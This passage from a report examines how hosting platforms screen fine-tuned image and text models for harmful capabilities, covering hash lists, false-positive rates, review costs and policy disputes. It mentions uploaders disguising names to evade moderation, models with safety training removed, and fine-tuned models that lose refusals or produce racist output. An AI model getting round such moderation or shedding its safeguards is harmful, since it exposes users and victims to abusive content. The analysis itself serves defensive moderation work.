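The researchers generated pictures with 170 of the harmful models and 18 of their base models. On prompts that matched each model's advertised purpose, the harmful models had an average harm score of 3.42 out of 5, compared with 3.07 for the base models. Adding the trigger words raised the harmful models' average to 3.49. The gap is small, partly because the base models were already fairly good at making harmful pictures. The test used only two prompts per category and one model judge, so it is weak evidence about any single model.

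Some uploaders choose model names and page text with automated moderation in mind. Wang and colleagues found 66 models whose names disguised a sensitive word with altered spelling. They also found four developers who had added long lists of politically sensitive phrases, unrelated to the models' output, to the pages of 12 models. The developers hoped to use the phrases to trace stolen copies. Strict sites might also remove a copy because of the phrases, which would unknowingly enforce the developer's claim to the file.

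### Copies that a hash list misses

Hash lists work well against people who re-upload the same file. They would be more useful if platforms shared them, as Wang and colleagues recommend, because an archive can keep a model available after its original site removes it.

Ordinary compression changes a file's cryptographic hash, though, so a compressed copy no longer matches the original. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for text models whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training, covering January 2024 to March 2026. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies per original. A platform that removed every original and blocked its exact hash would leave all those copies online.

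The platform could instead follow the links between a model and its declared derivatives, or look at who uploads the copies. Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies. One of them, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Similarly, a single user was responsible for 975 of the celebrity image models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. Reviewing the busiest accounts therefore adds little work to file checks, although 61% of the people who removed safety training from text models had published only one such model.

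A fingerprint that survives compression might also help. Africa and colleagues' age detector still worked on adapters stored at four bits per number, but recognising a copy of one particular adapter is a different task from recognising a category.

### Text models that advertise nothing

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of text models used in cybercrime, calls finding such models at scale the biggest barrier to studying them. Keyword searches have since found thousands. 10a Labs collected 17,727 candidates and used GPT-5 to sort them, leaving 12,360 repositories connected with removing safety training. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) surveyed 8,608 repositories of modified text models but tested only 20 models with unsafe prompts. Finding models by their descriptions is evidently much easier than testing them.

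Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training without the maker intending or noticing it. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) tested 100 text models, including widely used medical and legal variants. They found large changes in safety, and the same model often improved on some tests and got worse on others. One favourable safety score on a model's page is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

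*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of high-risk medical questions, compared with 61.2% for one medical variant and 4.8% for another. A platform would know from either variant's description that the model was for medicine.

Even an accurate description of a model's training data would help a platform only partly, because models trained on the same data can differ widely in how often they comply with harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results from repeatedly fine-tuning the same Llama model. After training on maths problems, the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests in all three runs. After training on a general collection of instructions, it complied with 34%, 47% or 59%, depending on the seed, a number that sets the random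 choices made during training.

Platforms therefore have to prompt these models and repeat the prompts. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a fine-tuned model refused a harmful request on one try and produced racist comments on another. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also leave a model answering safety questions incoherently. An automatic judge might label nonsense as harmless, so the platform also has to check that the model still works.

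For text models, the quick early checks save less work. Metadata can identify many models whose makers removed the safety training on purpose, and the published weight checks look for backdoors, but neither would find a medical variant that has stopped refusing harmful requests without its makers intending it. If a platform tested 200 new variants a day, roughly the rate at which Qwen derivatives arrive, with 500 outputs each, it would have to label 100,000 outputs a day.

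### When harmful uploads are rare

Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploads are harmful, and a screen catches all 100 but wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900, which is 1,998 uploads. Fewer than 5% of its 2,098 flags are correct.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on the false positive rate and on how common harm is:

| Harmful uploads in 100,000 | False positive rate | Total flags if the screen misses nothing | Correct flags |
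|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1,099 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 2% | 2,098 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 4.21% | 4,306 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 2% | 2,010 | 0.5% |

The CSAM classifier of Suriyakumar and colleagues wrongly flagged 4.21% of ordinary FLUX adapters. If 100 uploads were harmful, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half the flags to be correct. By the rule of three, a developer would need to test roughly 3,000 harmless adapters without a false flag to show that the rate was that low.

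The screen may also miss some harmful adapters. The same classifier caught all 18 CSAM adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but from 18 cases alone, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%. At that rate, 15 harmful adapters would pass in this example. Some might then be prompted automatically to test for another category, so a low CSAM score reduces the legal risk of prompting but doesn't remove it.

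Using two checks can reduce either kind of mistake, but usually increases the other. Suppose each check catches 90% of harmful uploads and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. If the platform acts when either check flags an upload, it catches 99 of the 100 harmful uploads but wrongly flags about 3,956 harmless ones. If it acts only when both checks flag an upload, it wrongly flags about 40 but catches only 81. A sequence in which only flagged uploads move on works like the second rule, because a harmful upload is missed if any stage clears it. The early stages should therefore have low cut-offs, even though this produces more false alarms for later stages to clear.

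Real checks are unlikely to make independent mistakes. For example, an adapter for illustrating children's books could receive a high age score from both the weight fingerprint and an activation check. A platform should measure how often its checks fail on the same adapters before it relies on figures like these.

Checking a random sample of the uploads that passed the screen would reveal little about the harmful ones it missed. If 15 of the roughly 98,000 adapters that passed were harmful, a full audit of 1,000 chosen at random would have only about a 14% chance of including at least one. The platform would learn more by testing the screen on adapters already known to be harmful. For CSAM, an authorised organisation would have to run that test.

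### Hours, computing time and money

Without screening, human reviewers would have to look at five million outputs for 10,000 variants with 500 outputs each. At 10 seconds per output, that would take about 13,900 hours, or around seven years of full-time work for one person. If several people labelled each output to settle disagreements, the hours would multiply by the number of labellers.

The automated methods vary even more in the compute they need. The table combines published running times and settings with simple multiplication. It gives only a rough idea of scale, because the methods ran on different machines and measure different things.

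| Method | Work per variant | Work for 10,000 variants |
|---|---|---|
| People viewing 500 outputs | 83 minutes | 13,900 hours |
| Weight fingerprint (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | Calculations on 16 matrices | No graphics processor needed |
| Gaussian probing with 512 noise samples | 15,360 network runs | About 154 million network runs |
| PAIA, one concept | 483 seconds | 1,340 hours |
| PAIA, ten concepts | About 16 minutes | 2,700 hours |
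| Prompt searches compared with PAIA, one concept | 931–2,010 seconds | 2,600–5,600 hours |
| ADVPIE, 330 starting prompts | 37 hours, plus picture generation | 370,000 hours, plus picture generation |

The fingerprint is the obvious choice for checking every upload. Gaussian probing saves less computing than it first appears to. Its 15,360 network runs are equivalent to generating about 256 pictures, assuming 30 steps per picture and two noise predictions per step. That is roughly half the computing needed for the 500 outputs in the human review example, so most of the saving comes from having no pictures to label. Suriyakumar and colleagues used only four noise samples for FLUX, which cuts the total to 120 runs, but false alarms on ordinary adapters were more common there. It is therefore unclear how far a platform could safely reduce the number of samples.

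The comparison changes if, for illustration, a reviewer costs $20 an hour and a graphics processor $2. The human review would then cost about $278,000, and PAIA would cost about $5,400 for ten concepts, assuming one processor. ADVPIE, which ran on four processors, would cost about $2.9 million before generating any pictures. A thorough automated search of every variant could therefore cost about ten times as much as having people look at 500 outputs from each, which is a strong reason to reserve such searches for suspicious uploads.

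A model judge is cheaper than a human reviewer if each label costs less than about 5.6 cents, the price of a 10-second human label at $20 an hour. But the platform still needs human labels to measure the judge's error rate, which can differ between variants. Having people check a random 200 outputs from each of 10,000 variants would take 5,600 hours, about 40% of the time needed to label every output by hand.

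Most of the saving has to come from testing fewer variants. If the early checks flagged 2% of the 10,000 variants, the platform would generate outputs from only 200. People could review all 100,000 outputs in about 280 hours. If an automatic labeller flagged 12% of the outputs and people reviewed only those, the work would fall to about 33 hours, plus the time to check a random sample of the rest.

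### What hosting platforms do now

Published rules differ considerably between platforms. Wang and colleagues read the policies of seven sites. For each kind of model, the table shows how many of these sites prohibit or restrict it and how many such models the researchers found. A model can appear in several rows.

| Advertised purpose | Sites with a rule, out of seven | Models found |
|---|---|---|
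| Likeness of a real person | 7 | 935 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 7 | 9,065 |
| Hate, harassment and extremism | 7 | 1 |
| Minors in sexual contexts | 5 | 1,105 |
| Explicit sexual content | 4 | 9,623 |
| Death, dismemberment and injuries | 4 | 128 |
| Sexualised poses, angles and props | 3 | 17,499 |

The two sites with no specific rule on minors may cover such models under broader rules on criminal conduct. The very low count for hate probably reflects the limits of the search more than the number of such models, since people who make them have good reason to avoid the obvious keywords. The count for real people is far below the 34,439 celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues found, but the two studies searched differently and more than a year apart.

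Enforcement seems to depend heavily on what uploaders and users report. Yuan and colleagues write that platforms' checks in 2025 relied on user-supplied tags, with little automation or verification. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, Civitai still depends on users or outsiders to tell it about harmful models. Hugging Face also relies heavily on user reports, and people are less likely to report a repository whose page is blank. Wang and colleagues examined 942 Hugging Face repositories that store files for the archive mentioned earlier, and 80% had no model card or an empty one.

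Hawkins and colleagues cite a progress report in which Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM and was removing about 5 to 10 models a month. The blocked uploads are hard to reconcile with a system that finds harmful models only through notifications. Civitai may have recognised them from their descriptions or by matching known files. The number of similar models that went undetected is unknown, so a detection rate can't be calculated from the 400 blocked attempts.

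A rule can also fail because it covers too little. When Hawkins and colleagues examined Civitai's policy in early 2025, it banned suggestive pictures of real people on the site but did not clearly ban models for making them, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest sample pictures. Hugging Face had a broader rule against content published without the consent of the people it represents, yet the researchers found nearly 200 deepfake models there.

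Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, many harmful models from Civitai appeared on the archive. Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that developers were choosing a more permissive site. But every harmful model they found on the archive was a copy from somewhere else, so archivists may instead have been saving files they expected to lose. The number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

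Many platforms accept text models whose safety training has been removed. According to a news report carried by the public radio station WYSU (2026), people can download these models, and the tools for making them, from Hugging Face and GitHub. The report describes the models as potentially both useful and dangerous. Because people run them on their own computers, the original developers can't see what anyone asks them.

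### Wrongful removal and who sets the categories

At a false positive rate of 2%, the detector flags one harmless creator in 50. If the platform deletes flagged uploads automatically, those people lose their work because of a score they probably can't examine. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that automated filtering could drift towards censorship without clear policies and human oversight. They also say that someone has to decide which capabilities are unacceptable before any detector can look for them.

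Disagreement over categories can matter more than the detector's mistakes. Wang and colleagues' definition of harm is a reasonable way to map what platforms object to, but it adopts the strictest site's rule for each category. Of the 23,947 models, 73% are labelled for sexualised poses, angles and props, which only three of the sites restrict. Many of those models have other labels too, but some break no rule on the site that hosts them.

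This complicates the proposal for platforms to share lists of removed models. If one site copied another's list automatically, it would enforce rules that its own users had never agreed to. Each entry could instead state the reason for removal, and the receiving site could act only on the categories it also forbids. This is much less of a problem for lists of CSAM models, because many countries ban the material these models produce and platforms have little freedom to permit it.

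Makers of text models without safety training can argue that their models also have legitimate uses. There is some support for this in 10a Labs' review of 1,643 applications it found on GitHub, which classified 25% as explicitly malicious and 75% as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. 10a Labs also points out that removing the safeguards is always a deliberate choice, but this doesn't show what the person wanted to do with the model. Banning all such models would affect security researchers as well as criminals, while allowing them means the platform distributes models that some people will certainly misuse.

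For models of real people, the main dispute is over who has to prove consent. Civitai stated in its early 2025 policy that "everyone has the right to their own likeness", but left people to request removal themselves. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that platforms ask uploaders for evidence of consent before hosting a model. This would protect people who never learn that a model of them exists, including some with small social media followings. It would also block satire and other uses of public figures unless the platform made exceptions, which someone would have to judge.

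Platforms could also ask creators for better documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist on which creators record whether they compared the model's safety with its base model's and how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards. Measured results are optional, so a platform would often still have to take the creator's word. An honest hobbyist might also find the tests too expensive.

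The platform's response to a flag can limit the damage from mistakes. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that creators often label adult models as safe for general audiences, and suggest using their detector to correct such labels. A wrong label is easier to reverse than a deletion. Withholding a suspected CSAM adapter during an investigation is easier to justify, because the platform can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

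Creators need some explanation to challenge a decision, but a detailed one could help an offender adjust the next upload until it passes. A platform could name the category of violation and offer a human review without revealing the score or the features behind it. Appeals will correct only some of the mistakes, since many people will give up or upload elsewhere, so reviewers could also check a random sample of removals.
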